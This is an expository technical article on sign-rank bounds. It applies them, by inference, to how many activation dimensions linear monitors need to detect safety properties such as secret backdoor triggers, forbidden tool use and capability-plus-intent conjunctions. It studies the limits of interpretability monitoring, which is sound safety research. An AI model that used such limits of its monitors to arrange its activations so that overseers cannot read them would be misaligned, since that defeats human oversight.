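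| Attributes | Parities | Sign-rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 or 7 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 256 to 2,401 |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 to 117,649 |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 5,793 to 235,298 |

On a layer with 4,096 coordinates, linear monitors with thresholds produce matrices of rank at most 4,097. Forster's bound requires a rank of at least 2^12, or 4,096, for 24 attributes, so it doesn't rule out reading every parity from this layer. For 25 attributes the required rank rises to at least 2^12.5, or about 5,793, so no network can make every parity linearly readable from this layer, however it arranges its activations.

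The activation has ample room to record which attributes hold. This takes only 25 bits, and at 8 bits per coordinate the activation can store 32,768. A network could give each attribute its own coordinate, and a simple program could then compute any parity by counting. But no single arrangement of the information works for all 33 million weighted sums.

A network could still make any 4,096 of these parities readable by giving each its own coordinate. It could make some larger sets readable with fewer coordinates, since all 65,536 parities of 16 attributes fit into 2,401.

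Forster's bound also limits how many parities linear monitors can read from a layer. If we keep only m of the rows, they are still perpendicular, and the bound becomes √m. Linear monitors on 4,096 coordinates can therefore read at most 4,097², or about 16.8 million, parities without error. That is about half of all parities of 25 attributes, and 0.0015% of those of 40 attributes. With only 20 directions, low-rank monitors can read at most 21² = 441 parities, which is fewer than the 512 parities of nine attributes.

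All of this applies to monitors that are right on every combination. Bindua, Hatami and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* that large parity families need far fewer dimensions if each monitor may err on a fixed share of inputs.

The combinations also have to occur in the inputs. Each row of a property matrix has length √n and each column has length √m, so the spectral norm is at least as large as either. Forster's bound therefore can't exceed the square root of the number of properties or the square root of the number of inputs, whichever is smaller. It can show that 4,096 coordinates are too few only if there are more than 16.8 million properties and more than 16.8 million inputs. On a test set of a million conversations, it can't prove that any set of properties needs more than 1,000 dimensions. The counting argument shows that much smaller tables can need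 more than 4,096 dimensions, but Alon and colleagues knew of no explicit N by N table with sign-rank significantly above √N.

### Why VC dimension gives only a lower bound

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of properties is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. It determines roughly how many labelled examples a learner needs to find the right property in the family.

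Sign-rank is never smaller than VC dimension. Any k + 1 vectors with k coordinates are linearly dependent, so some combination of them, with coefficients that are not all zero, equals the zero vector. Suppose each input is labelled +1 if its coefficient is positive and −1 otherwise. If a monitor without a threshold gave every input a score with the right sign, the same combination of the scores would be positive. But that combination is the score of the zero vector, which is zero. So k coordinates can't produce every labelling of k + 1 inputs.

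Frick, Hosseini and Vasileuski (2026), in *A Z2-Topological Framework for Sign-rank Lower Bounds*, describe this bound as typically weak, because VC dimension captures only local structure. For example, the family of parities over b attributes has VC dimension exactly b. If b inputs each have a different single attribute, a parity holds for one of them exactly when the parity's set contains that input's attribute, so the 2^b parities label these inputs in every possible way. Labeling b + 1 inputs in every possible way would take twice as many properties as the family has. For 25 attributes, the bound therefore requires only 25 dimensions, while Forster's bound requires 5,793.

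Tables with VC dimension 1 have sign-rank at most 3, but a VC dimension of 2 no longer guarantees a small sign-rank. Alon and colleagues proved that some N by N tables with VC dimension 2 have sign-rank of order √N/log N. No such table has sign-rank above order √N.

The proof starts from a projective plane, a finite geometry with N points and N lines in which any two lines meet in exactly one point. The points serve as inputs and the lines as properties, and a property holds for the points on its line. In the table of inputs and properties, about N^{3/2} entries are +1, meaning that the property holds for the input, and no two properties both hold for the same two inputs. If any selection of the +1 entries is changed to −1, the VC dimension stays at 2 or below. Labelling three inputs in every way would require one property that holds for all three and another that holds for only the first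 two, but two properties can't share two inputs.

This gives about 2^(N^{3/2}) different tables with VC dimension at most 2. By Warren's theorem, there are too few tables of low sign-rank to include them all, so some have sign-rank of order √N/log N or more. With 4,096 coordinates, there must be about 50 billion properties and as many inputs before this argument guarantees an unreadable table.

The upper limit comes from placing the inputs along a line. If the answer for each property switches at most s times along the line, then a polynomial of degree at most s can be positive at the inputs where the property holds and negative at the others. A network could store the powers 1, t, t² and so on up to t^s of each input's position t, and a linear monitor could use the polynomial's coefficients as weights, so s + 1 coordinates are enough. For VC dimension 2, some ordering of the inputs keeps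 s to order √N. For rare properties that each hold for at most Δ inputs, the answer switches at most 2Δ times, so 2Δ + 1 coordinates are enough however many inputs there are.

Rarity also weakens Forster's bound. If every property holds for the same small number of inputs, and every input has the same small number of properties, most entries in each row are −1, which makes the spectral norm large. When at most a third of the entries are positive, the norm is at least N/3, so the bound is at most 3. Alon and colleagues avoid this by replacing the table with any real matrix that has the same signs and no entry smaller than 1 in absolute value. Giving the rare +1 entries more weight offsets the many −1 entries and lowers the norm. For the original projective-plane table, this version gives a lower bound of N^{1/4} on the sign-rank.

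### Tables that resist analysis

The sign-rank for a given list of safety properties is hard to compute, since even deciding whether a table has sign-rank at most 3 is NP-hard. Alon and colleagues propose an efficient approximation algorithm, but for an N-by-N table it is only guaranteed to come within a factor of order N/log N, which is almost no guarantee when the table is large.

There are also few ways to prove that a table has high sign-rank. Frick and colleagues count three general methods: VC dimension, variants of Forster's argument, and the search for large blocks of equal entries, which every table of low sign-rank must contain. For some N by N tables, the sign-rank grows as a power of N, but none of the three methods can give a lower bound better than a constant.

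Intuition about sign-rank has also proved unreliable. *Structure in Communication Complexity and Constant-Cost Complexity Classes* (2024) discusses a family of properties, one for each reference input. An input has the property if it differs from the reference in exactly one attribute. Göös, Harms, Imbach and Sokolov proved that the sign-rank of the table of inputs and properties stays constant as attributes are added, contrary to an earlier conjecture that it grows without limit. A fixed number of coordinates is therefore enough for every property in the family.

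## Which families of safety properties need many dimensions?

How many dimensions a family of properties needs depends surprisingly little on how many properties it contains or how hard they are to describe. Theorists know the sign-rank, or at least its growth rate, for several natural families, and some of these have the same form as properties a safety team might want to detect. The published results concern only tables of +1s and −1s, so applying them to monitoring tasks is an inference. Each row of the table below represents a family, with one property for every possible limit, trigger or list.

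In the last column, O(x) means at most a constant times x, Ω(x) means at least a constant times x, and Θ(x) means both. The constants are mostly unknown.

| Family | Monitoring task of the same form (inferred) | Sign-rank |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | The agent has spent more than this limit | 2 |
| Equality | The prompt is exactly this secret trigger | 3 |
| k-Hamming distance | The prompt differs from this known attack in exactly k of n attributes | at most 2^O(k), for every n |
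| Disjointness | The agent has used none of the tools on this list, out of n tools | n + 1 |
| Parity | An odd number of these attributes hold, out of b attributes | at least 2^(b/2) |
| AND of ORs | The agent ran an approved check in every one of m categories | 2^Ω(m) to 2^O(m log m) |
| Two majorities | Most of these capability indicators and most of these intent indicators hold, out of n each | n^Θ(log n) |
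| Two half-spaces | A capability score and an intent score, each on d very precise coordinates, both pass their thresholds | 2^Θ(d) |

### Matching a secret trigger takes two coordinates

A backdoored model behaves normally until its prompt contains a secret phrase, the trigger. If the trigger is five tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^25 candidates. Two coordinates in a layer are still enough to give every candidate its own linear monitor, as they were for the million inputs on a circle. Placing the candidates on a parabola also works and gives the monitors simple weights.

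Number the candidates, and give the input that consists of candidate t the activation (t, t²), a point on a parabola. The monitor for candidate s has weights (2s, −1) and threshold s² − ½. Its score is

$$2st - t^2 = s^2 - (s-t)^2$$

which equals s² when t = s and is at most s² − 1 otherwise. The monitor for candidate 7, for example, has weights (14, −1) and threshold 48.5. Candidate 7 scores 49, its neighbours 6 and 8 both score 48, and candidate 100 scores −8,600.

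One coordinate is not enough, because a threshold on a line can isolate only the lowest or the highest value. Alon and colleagues show that the sign-rank is exactly 3 when there are four or more candidates. Two coordinates without thresholds are not enough for four candidates. The four monitors are then four lines through the origin, which divide the plane into eight sectors. Crossing a line changes one monitor's answer, so the number of answers that differ between two sectors is the number of lines crossed on the shorter way around the origin. Four candidates would need four sectors, every pair of which differs in exactly two answers. But only two sectors differ from any given sector in two answers, one on each side, and they differ from each other in four.

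The parabola requires very high precision, because its second coordinate runs up to 10^50 and the monitor has to detect a difference of 1. A layer can avoid this by using more coordinates, each with much lower precision. A candidate's number has 84 binary digits, and the network could store each digit as +1 or −1. If the monitor uses its own trigger's digits as weights, a match scores 84 and everything else scores 82 or less.

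A real trigger may also sit anywhere in a long prompt. If a prompt contains up to k candidate phrases t₁, …, t_k, the expression

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - (s-t_1)^2 (s-t_2)^2 \cdots (s-t_k)^2$$

is positive exactly when candidate s is one of them. It is a polynomial in s of degree 2k, so the network can store its coefficients and the monitor for s can use the powers of s as weights. The leading coefficient is always −1, so the threshold can absorb it, and 2k coordinates are enough however many candidates there are.

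A trigger can still be hard to find. The right weights depend on the trigger, so whoever sets them must know it or have examples of it. A trained network also may not arrange its activations in any of these ways.

### Limits, near matches and forbidden lists

Spending limits are greater-than tests and need just one coordinate, the amount spent. But they can't keep a fixed margin as the number of limits grows, while equality tests can keep one however many candidates there are. *Randomized Communication and Implicit Representations for Matrices and Graphs of Small Sign-Rank* (Harms and Zamaraev, 2023) compares the two in a version of the two-party game where Alice and Bob share random coin flips and must be right with a fixed probability well above one half. Alice and Bob can test equality with two bits by hashing their inputs, and they will be right three times in four regardless of the number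 of candidates. For greater-than with N limits, the number of bits they need grows like log log N. A family can keep a fixed margin as it grows only if the number of bits stays constant.

Attackers often alter a known prompt slightly, so near matches matter as much as exact ones. The sign-rank is constant for prompts that differ from a reference in exactly one attribute. *Sign-Rank of k-Hamming Distance is Constant* (Göös, Harms and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that the sign-rank for a difference of exactly k attributes is at most 2^O(k), regardless of the total number of attributes.

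Their method shows when yes-or-no tests combine cheaply. Suppose that some low-rank matrix R is zero exactly where a test passes. For an exact match, R can have the entries t − s, which gives it rank 2. Now take a rule that uses score A if the test passes and score B if it fails. The combined score

$$A + \gamma R^2 B$$

with a large positive constant γ has the right sign everywhere. Where R is zero, only A remains, and elsewhere the second term outweighs the first. (All products here are entry by entry.) If R has rank r, the combined matrix has rank at most the rank of A plus r² times the rank of B. A rule that runs q such tests in sequence therefore has sign-rank at most (1 + r²)^q. For three exact-match tests this is 125, whatever the number of triggers and whatever the rule does with the answers.

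A monitor that tolerates more changes needs more dimensions. Frick and colleagues analysed an easier version of the task, in which the monitor must flag inputs that differ from the reference in at most k attributes, must pass those that differ in at least n − k, and may do either for inputs in between. It can check 2k + 1 attributes and flag the input if most of them match the reference, so 2k + 1 dimensions are enough. They proved that about 2k are also necessary when k is large. A monitor that flags every input within k changes and passes all others also solves the easier version, so it needs at least as many dimensions.

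Lists of forbidden tools also need few dimensions relative to their number. Suppose an agent has access to n tools, and each property is one of the 2^n possible lists of tools that it must not use in some setting. The network can give each tool a coordinate that is 1 if the agent has used it and 0 otherwise. A monitor then adds up the coordinates on its list and flags totals above ½. Alon and colleagues showed that the sign-rank of this family's table is exactly n + 1, so n coordinates are both sufficient and necessary. For example, an agent with 500 tools needs 500 coordinates to cover all 2^500 lists.

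The parity family has the same inputs and lists but a different rule. A parity monitor flags an agent that has used an odd number of the listed tools, and for 500 tools this takes at least about 2^250 dimensions. The gap is easiest to understand through the overlap, the number of listed tools that the agent has used. As the overlap grows, "at least one" changes its answer once. "Between two and four" changes its answer twice, so a quadratic polynomial in the overlap has the right sign. The square of the overlap expands into terms for single tools and pairs of tools, so for 50 tools this rule needs at most 50 + 1,225 = 1,275 coordinates. Parity changes its answer at every step, so the same method would use a coordinate for every possible group of tools.

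Large parities seem unnatural as things to monitor. It is hard to think of a safety reason to check whether an odd number of 25 attributes hold, although "the agent did as asked" is a parity of two attributes, up to sign. If the theorems matter for safety, it is more likely through properties that require several conditions at once.

### An approved check in every category

Suppose an agent must run at least one approved check in each of m categories, such as testing, security review and rollback planning, before it releases code. Each category contains m² possible checks, and every project approves its own selection. A run satisfies a project's property if it includes an approved check in every category. Razborov and Sherstov (2008) proved in *The Sign-Rank of AC0* that this family of properties has sign-rank 2^Ω(m). The family of opposite properties, that a run lacks an approved check in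 at least one category, has the same sign-rank because negation only reverses the signs.

A single category needs only m² coordinates, because it is the forbidden-list problem with a list of approved checks. The exponential growth comes from requiring all m categories together. One arrangement that works counts the approved checks that the agent ran in each category and multiplies the counts. The product is at least 1 if every category has a check and 0 if any category has none. Expanding the product takes one coordinate for every way to pick one check from each category, or (m²)^m in total. Three categories of nine checks need 729 coordinates in this arrangement, and four categories of 16 checks need 65,536. The lower bound shows that no arrangement can avoid exponential growth, but it doesn't give the m at which a layer with 4,096 coordinates becomes too small.

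This result is striking because the property is simple enough for a person to verify with a checklist and for a circuit with three layers of AND and OR gates to compute. Functions computed by such circuits with only one or two layers have at most polynomial sign-rank. This one family also settled a question that Babai, Frankl and Simon asked in 1986 about the power of unbounded-error protocols.

The proof starts from Minsky and Papert's observation that no low-degree polynomial has the right sign on every input to an AND of ORs like this one. Razborov and Sherstov strengthened this by showing that a low-degree polynomial that agrees even slightly with this function must stay within tight limits on every input. This let them apply a modified form of Forster's argument, which covers every possible arrangement of activations, not only polynomial ones.

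With n items in total, the bound is 2^Ω(n^(1/3)). Deeper circuits can have higher sign-rank. For any ε > 0, Sherstov and Wu constructed constant-depth circuits with sign-rank exp(Ω(n^(1−ε))) in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC^0* (2019). The highest possible value is 2^n.

### When capability and intent must both be present

The checklist combines many conditions, but two can be enough to require many dimensions. For example, a monitor might look for conversations in which the user has both the capability and the intent to do harm. Either one alone may be harmless, as when a chemist asks a technical question without hostile intent or someone makes an angry remark without the means to act on it.

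If the network stores capability as +1 or −1 on one coordinate and intent as +1 or −1 on another, a linear monitor can add them and flag totals above 1. A linear monitor can fail if the scores are graded, with any score above zero meaning that the condition holds. A conversation with capability 3 and intent −1 is then harmless, and so is one with capability −1 and intent 3, but their midpoint, (1, 1), is harmful. Because the midpoint lies in the convex hull of the harmless conversations, no linear monitor on these two coordinates can classify all three correctly.

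A network could fix this for one pair of scores by adding a coordinate for the conjunction. It is harder to handle every pair at once, when any capability monitor can be paired with any intent monitor. Some families allow this without extra dimensions. For example, "the first phrase is this trigger and the second phrase is that one" is an exact match with a longer phrase, so its sign-rank is still 3.

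Bun, Mande and Thaler (2019), in *Sign-Rank Can Increase Under Intersection*, found the first family for which a conjunction needs substantially more dimensions than its parts. In safety terms, the input has n yes-or-no indicators of capability and n of intent. A property selects some indicators from each group and holds if at least half of those selected in each group are present. For one group, n dimensions are enough, because a monitor can count how many of the selected indicators are present. For both groups, the number of dimensions needed (the sign-rank) is n^Θ(log n), which grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than 2^n. In the two-party game, the communication needed rises from O(log n) bits to Θ(log² n) bits.

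This left open whether a conjunction could need exponentially more dimensions than its parts. Halstenberg and Reischuk had asked in 1988 whether properties with low-communication unbounded-error protocols always have conjunctions with such protocols. Bun and Juvekar proved in October 2026 that they don't. The paper began when they prompted OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for ways to improve the 2019 result. The model produced what appeared to be complete proofs of an exponential gap in sign-rank, and they worked with it further to simplify the argument and strengthen the bound.

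In their family, each input has two parts, and each part is a vector of d whole numbers between −M and M. We can think of one part as the layer's record of capability and the other as its record of intent. Each property has two weight vectors of the same form, one for each part, and holds when both weighted sums are at least 0. (Bun and Juvekar use the opposite sign, which makes no difference.) Either condition alone has sign-rank d or d + 1. If M is at least 2^(cd) for a suitable constant c, the conjunction has sign-rank at least 2^Ω(d), and when M is of this order the sign-rank is 2^Θ(d). In the two-party game, the communication needed rises from about log d bits for either condition alone to order d bits for the conjunction.

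### Why no arrangement serves every pair

Bun and Juvekar prove the lower bound by bounding the average margin. An arrangement assigns a unit vector to every input and every property, and its average margin is, roughly, the average absolute value of the scores. Since the sign-rank is at least 1 divided by the largest average margin, they need to show that the average margin is at most 2^−Ω(d) for every arrangement, in any number of dimensions.

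They begin by replacing the whole-number vectors with points on a sphere. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two parts of an input and y₁ and y₂ the two weight vectors, all of length one. Whether the property holds depends only on the two inner products

$$s_1 = x_1 \cdot y_1, \qquad s_2 = x_2 \cdot y_2$$

and it holds when both are positive. An arrangement could still give very different scores to two cases with the same s₁ and s₂. But on a sphere, all pairs of points with the same inner product are rotations of one another. Bun and Juvekar use this symmetry to average the arrangement's score over all cases with given s₁ and s₂, and they call the result H(s₁, s₂). All the scores in one average have the same sign, so none of them cancel. H therefore has the right sign everywhere, and its average absolute value is the same as that of the original scores.

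Averaging also makes H very smooth. When s₁ and s₂ are both within 1/16 of zero, a polynomial of degree about d/2 matches H to within 2^−Ω(d).

Yet no polynomial of any degree has the signs that H requires, which are positive in the upper-right quadrant of the plane and negative in the other three. Close to the origin, the terms of lowest degree outweigh the others, so they must have the right signs on their own. If their degree is even, reversing the signs of both s₁ and s₂ leaves these terms unchanged, so they have the same sign in the upper-right and lower-left quadrants, where H requires opposite signs. If their degree is odd, reversing both signs reverses the sign of these terms, so they have opposite signs in the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, where both should be negative. For example, s₁s₂ and s₁ + s₂ are both positive in the upper-right quadrant, but the product is also positive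 in the lower-left, and the sum is also positive at (3, −1).

H has the right signs, and a polynomial of moderate degree approximates it closely. Since no polynomial has the right signs, the approximating polynomial must be zero, so near the origin H can be no larger than the approximation error. Nearly all cases are near the origin, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, their inner product is typically around 1/64. The average margin is therefore exponentially small, and the sign-rank is exponentially large.

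The last step is to return from the sphere to whole numbers. Rounding a point to a grid can flip the sign of an inner product that is close to zero, so the proof has to allow for wrong signs in a narrow band around each axis. This weakens the argument about quadrants, because a polynomial of high enough degree can have the right signs everywhere outside the bands. This degree grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the width of the band. To rule out every degree up to order d, the bands must be as narrow as 2^−Ω(d) and the grid about equally fine, so each coordinate in the hard family needs a number of bits proportional to d.

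### Does the hard family fit in a real layer?

Networks usually store each activation coordinate in 16 bits or fewer. At d = 4,096, the hard family needs some constant multiple of 4,096 bits per coordinate, so it requires far more precision than real activations have.

Coarser activations still pay a price for conjunctions, but a smaller one, as an upper bound from the same paper implies. It approximates the sign of each weighted sum by a ratio of two polynomials. The two ratios add up to about 2 if both conditions hold and to about 0 or −2 otherwise, so subtracting 1 gives an expression with the right sign. Multiplying by the squares of the denominators turns this into an ordinary polynomial of some degree D, and the network can store one coordinate for each product of up to D of its values. The sign-rank is therefore at most

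$$\binom{2d + D + 2}{D}$$

where D grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest weighted sums in absolute value, after a shift of ½ that keeps them away from zero. With order d bits per coordinate, D is of order d and the bound is exponential. With a fixed number of bits, D is only of order log d, which brings the bound down to d^O(log d). This is the same type of growth that Bun, Mande and Thaler found for one-bit indicators, so at low precision a conjunction can still need more than any fixed power of d, but not exponentially many dimensions.

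This bound assumes that the weights are as coarse as the activations. Bun and Juvekar also prove that conjunctions of two half-spaces on n yes-or-no coordinates can need 2^Ω(√n) dimensions. They give each binary digit of the long whole numbers its own coordinate, which moves the precision from the activations to the weights, the largest of which are exponential in √n. A monitor with such weights would be extremely sensitive to errors in the coordinates with the largest weights.

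No one knows whether the sign-ranks of two properties limit the sign-rank of their conjunction. For a fixed d, the upper bound rises as M grows, and Bun and Juvekar leave open whether the true sign-rank does too. If it does, two properties of small sign-rank could have a conjunction of arbitrarily large sign-rank. Proving this would require a new method, because the average margin of a conjunction can't become small enough to show it.

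For a practical list of conjunctions, the number of component properties probably matters more than precision. For example, 100 capability properties and 100 intent properties form 10,000 possible pairs. If a network gives each of the 200 properties its own clean +1 or −1 coordinate, all 10,000 conjunctions are linearly readable, because a monitor can check each one by adding two coordinates. The exponential bound requires a much richer family, in which each part of the conjunction ranges over 2^Θ(d²) weight vectors while the layer contains only d numbers about it. Even for that family, a developer who can run the two monitors separately and combine their flags avoids the problem.

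## Do the limits survive if the monitor may make mistakes?

Under sign-rank, a family of properties is readable only if every monitor is right on every input, which no developer expects of a real monitor. Allowing errors removes most of the limit for parities and conjunctions but hardly changes it for some other families. For any family beyond the exact limit, the number of coordinates still sets a minimum error rate.

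### An error rate that holds for every mix of inputs

Chornomaz, Moran and Waknine (2024), in *On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces*, introduced approximate sign-rank. It is the smallest d for which some choice of d-coordinate activations v_x works as follows. For every property p and every probability distribution μ over the inputs, there are weights u with

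$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left[\operatorname{sign}(u \cdot v_x) \ne A_{p,x}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

The activations must be the same for all properties and distributions, but the weights may depend on both. A threshold counts as one of the d dimensions. With ε = 0 this is ordinary sign-rank, and with ε = ½ one dimension is always enough, because either "always yes" or "always no" is right at least half the time. (Approximate rank is a different quantity, which concerns the size of the entries as well as their signs.)

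Allowing errors can greatly reduce the number of dimensions needed to detect conjunctions of capability and intent. Without errors, these conjunctions need 2^Ω(d) dimensions when each part of the activation has d very precise coordinates. Bun and Juvekar show that 2d + 1 dimensions, made up of the coordinates of both parts and a constant, are enough at an error rate of one third. Their argument uses three rules: flag if the capability test passes, flag if the intent test passes, and never flag. If both tests pass, only the third rule is wrong. If exactly one test passes, only the rule based on that test is wrong. If neither passes, all three rules are right. At most one rule is therefore wrong on any input, so under any distribution the three error rates add up to at most 1, and at least one rule errs at most a third of the time.

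Approximate sign-rank can also be defined in terms of random monitors. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a family has approximate sign-rank at most d exactly when there are d-dimensional activations for which each property has a random choice of weights that errs with probability at most ε on every input. For the conjunction, we would pick one of the three rules at random.

A majority vote can then remove all the errors. According to an estimate that Bindua and colleagues use, if the error rate is 1% and there are a million inputs, the majority vote of some set of 29 linear monitors is right on every input. At an error rate of one third, 249 monitors are enough. For the conjunction, the three rules already form such a set, since at least two of them flag an input exactly when both tests pass. This doesn't contradict the exact bound, because a majority vote is not a weighted sum.

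The effect of errors varies greatly between families:

| Family | Dimensions without errors | Dimensions at a fixed error rate below ½ |
|---|---|---|
| All lists of forbidden tools, out of n tools | n + 1 | Θ(n) |
| Random table of n properties and n inputs | Θ(n) | Θ(n) |
| Hardest n by n tables of VC dimension 2 | between order √n/log n and order √n | at least order √n/log² n |
| Parities of b attributes | at least 2^(b/2) | between order b and b^O(√b) |
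| Conjunctions of two half-spaces, d precise coordinates each | 2^Θ(d) | at most 2d + 1 at error ⅓ |

### The order of the choices

Approximate sign-rank is still a strict requirement, because the activations have to work for every distribution, including one that an adversary picks after studying them. *Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) relaxes this with probabilistic dimension complexity, which allows random activations and requires only that the error, averaged over the random draws, be at most ε. In the distributional version, the designer also knows the input distribution in advance.

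| Measure | Order of the choices |
|---|---|
| Sign-rank | activations, then one monitor per property for all inputs |
| Approximate sign-rank | activations, input distribution, monitor |
| Probabilistic dimension complexity | a recipe for random activations, input distribution, random draw, monitor |
| Distributional version | input distribution, recipe, random draw, monitor |

Random activations can need far fewer dimensions than fixed ones. Suppose the inputs lie on a sphere in n dimensions and the properties are half-spaces with a margin of at least ⅓. By a bound that Chornomaz and colleagues use, projecting everything onto k random directions gives an error on any given property and input with probability at most 4e^(−k/72). So for any n, and any property and input distribution chosen before the draw, about 760 random directions give an error rate of at most 1% with probability 99%.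 Bindua and colleagues show that with fixed activations, the number of dimensions must grow at least like √(n/log n).

A fixed projection is weaker because anyone who knows its directions can find a pair of inputs on which the monitor must make a mistake. If a low-rank monitor uses fewer than n directions, some direction is perpendicular to all of them, and two inputs at opposite ends of it have identical projections. One of the properties separates these inputs by the widest possible margin, but any monitor that uses only the projection must get one of them wrong. A distribution of inputs chosen before the directions are drawn is very unlikely to concentrate on such a pair.

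Knowing the input distribution helps even more. Kamath and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions then depends only on the error rate ε and the VC dimension, not on the number of inputs. The network can use one coordinate for each of a limited set of representative properties, chosen so that every property in the family agrees with one of them on nearly all inputs. For VC dimension 2, this takes on the order of 1/ε² coordinates.

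The hard tables of VC dimension 2, which come from projective planes, therefore become easy when the distribution is known. With a million equally likely inputs, each property in such a table holds for at most about 1,000 of them, so a monitor that never flags anything is wrong at most about 0.1% of the time. These tables are hard only because approximate sign-rank also covers distributions that put half their weight on those 1,000 inputs.

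### Parities become much easier, at least for large families

Computing parities exactly with polynomials takes a coordinate for every possible group of attributes. Bindua and colleagues adapt a cheaper construction from Alman and Williams (2016), in *Probabilistic Rank and Matrix Rigidity*. It uses a random polynomial of degree D, where D is of order √b log(1/ε), that gives the right answer on each input with probability at least 1 − ε. The activation has one coordinate for every group of up to D attributes, which is 1 if the input has them all and 0 otherwise. The random polynomial affects only the monitor's weights, so the activations stay fixed. The total number of coordinates is

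$$b^{O(\sqrt{b}\,\log(1/\varepsilon))}$$

For large b, this is far below Forster's bound of 2^(b/2) for monitors that make no errors. The parity table has the smallest spectral norm possible for its size, so once monitors may err, a small spectral norm no longer guarantees that a family needs many dimensions.

The best lower bound, from the VC dimension, is only of order b. Better bounds may be hard to find. Kamath and colleagues point out that, for their own measures, a lower bound growing faster than every power of b would also show that small two-layer circuits of linear threshold units cannot compute these parities. That was a long-standing open problem in complexity theory when they wrote.

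Allowing errors saves far fewer dimensions for parities if the scores must be close to +1 or −1, rather than just have the correct sign. Let ε be half the average squared difference between the score and the correct value. Kamath and colleagues prove that reading all parities takes at least (1 − 2ε)2^b dimensions, even if the inputs are uniformly random and the network can be designed for that distribution. The parities are mutually perpendicular, so a space with few dimensions can capture only a small share of them. With 25 attributes and 4,096 coordinates, ε must be at least 0.4999 for some parity, while a monitor that always outputs 0 achieves 0.5.

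### What happens with 25 attributes?

If monitors must never err, 4,096 coordinates are too few for them to detect all parities of 25 attributes. The bounds above don't settle whether 4,096 coordinates are enough if monitors may err, say, 5% of the time.

The lower bound is no use here because it never exceeds 25. The upper bound is weak at this size, and its exponent contains an unknown constant. If we ignore that constant and the log(1/ε) factor, the bound is 25⁵, or about 9.8 million coordinates, even though 235,298 are enough for a monitor that makes no errors. With the same simplification, the bound is b^√b for b attributes, which falls below 2^(b/2) only when b exceeds 256. The construction would fit into 4,096 coordinates only if the polynomial had degree 3 or less, because there are 2,625 groups of one to three attributes and groups of four would add another 12,650.

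Very small error rates are an exception. If a set of inputs in d coordinates is not linearly separable, then some d + 2 of those inputs are already not separable. When these d + 2 inputs are equally likely and no others occur, every linear monitor gets at least one of them wrong, so its error rate is at least 1/(d + 2). Chornomaz and colleagues use this argument to prove that achieving a sufficiently small error rate is no easier than making no errors.

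For parities of 25 attributes on 4,096 coordinates, the lower bound on the error rate is 1/4,098, or about 0.024%. The same bound applies to any other family that this layer can't represent exactly. The bound is much higher for a low-rank monitor with 20 directions, which can't read all parities of nine attributes. For at least one of these parities, some mix of inputs forces an error rate of at least 1/22, or about 4.5%.

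These floors concern the worst property and the worst mix of inputs. For the average over all parities and all combinations of attributes, Alman and Williams note that any table of sign-rank r differs from the parity table in at least order 4^b/r entries. Forster's argument gives an explicit version. Each wrong sign can reduce the sum that the spectral norm bounds by at most 2, so the share of wrong entries is at least

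$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{r} - 2^{-b/2}\right)$$

With 20 directions (r = 21) and many attributes, the average error is therefore at least about 2.4%. With 4,096 coordinates and 25 attributes, it is at least 0.004%. The true averages could be much higher. Alman and Williams show that proving even a slightly stronger bound, with r^0.999 in place of r for suitably large r, would also prove that two-layer threshold circuits for these parities must be exponentially large.

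### Families that stay hard

Errors save at most a constant factor when a family can label many inputs in every possible way. The lists of forbidden tools, for example, produce all 2^n labellings of n episodes that each use a different one of the n tools. Linear monitors in d dimensions can produce only a limited number of labellings, and each of these is within the allowed error of a limited number of others. From this count, Bindua and colleagues derive the condition

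$$h(d/n) + h(\varepsilon) \ge 1$$

for d up to n/2, where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the binary entropy. For 500 tools, at least about 167 dimensions are necessary at an error rate of 1%, 60 at 10%, and 5 at one third. Perfect monitors need 501.

A similar limit applies to n independent attributes, each present in half the inputs, with one monitor per attribute. Kamath and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions must be proportional to n for any fixed error rate below one half. Random activations and advance knowledge of the input distribution reduce the required number by at most a constant factor.

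Random tables also remain hard for linear monitors that may make mistakes. If each monitor may err on 5% of the inputs, the earlier count for 100,000 properties and 100,000 inputs still shows that linear monitors on 4,096 coordinates can handle at most about 2^9,500,000,000 of the 2^10,000,000,000 possible tables.

That count fails for tables of VC dimension 2, because there are fewer such tables than ways to place the errors. Bindua and colleagues use the majority vote instead. If a table has approximate sign-rank d, a committee of order log n error-free linear monitors can replace each property, which gives a taller table of ordinary sign-rank at most d. There are too few of these taller tables to account for every table of VC dimension 2, so some tables of VC dimension 2 need at least order √n/log² n dimensions. For random tables, the same method gives order n/log² n, slightly less than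 the direct count gives.

A counting argument proves that hard tables exist but doesn't identify one. To show that a specific table is hard, Bindua and colleagues look at the size of its blocks in which every entry has the same sign. In such a block, either every property holds for every input or no property holds for any input. They prove that a table of approximate sign-rank d has a same-sign block covering at least a d^−O(d) share of the properties and a d^−O(d²) share of the inputs. A table with only small same-sign blocks must therefore have high approximate sign-rank.

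The proof starts from the fact that any large set of points in general position in d dimensions contains d clusters, each with a d^−O(d) share of the points, such that every hyperplane through the origin misses at least one cluster. Suppose first that the monitors make no errors. Each monitor's hyperplane misses some cluster, so its property has the same label throughout that cluster. There are d clusters and two labels, so at least a 1/(2d) fraction of the properties share the same cluster and label, and these properties form a block.

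With errors, each property has a random monitor. Let β be the lowest probability, over all pairs of inputs with opposite labels, that this monitor classifies both inputs correctly. At the start, β is at least 1 − 2ε. If at least half of the properties have a constant label on some cluster, a block appears as before. Otherwise, at least half have both labels in every cluster. For each of these properties, the monitor's random hyperplane misses some cluster with probability at least 1/d, and then it separates no pair inside that cluster. Discarding those cases raises β within the cluster by a factor of at least d/(d − 1). Many of these properties share such a cluster, and the argument repeats inside it. Since β can't exceed 1, a block must appear within O(d log(1/(1 − 2ε))) rounds.

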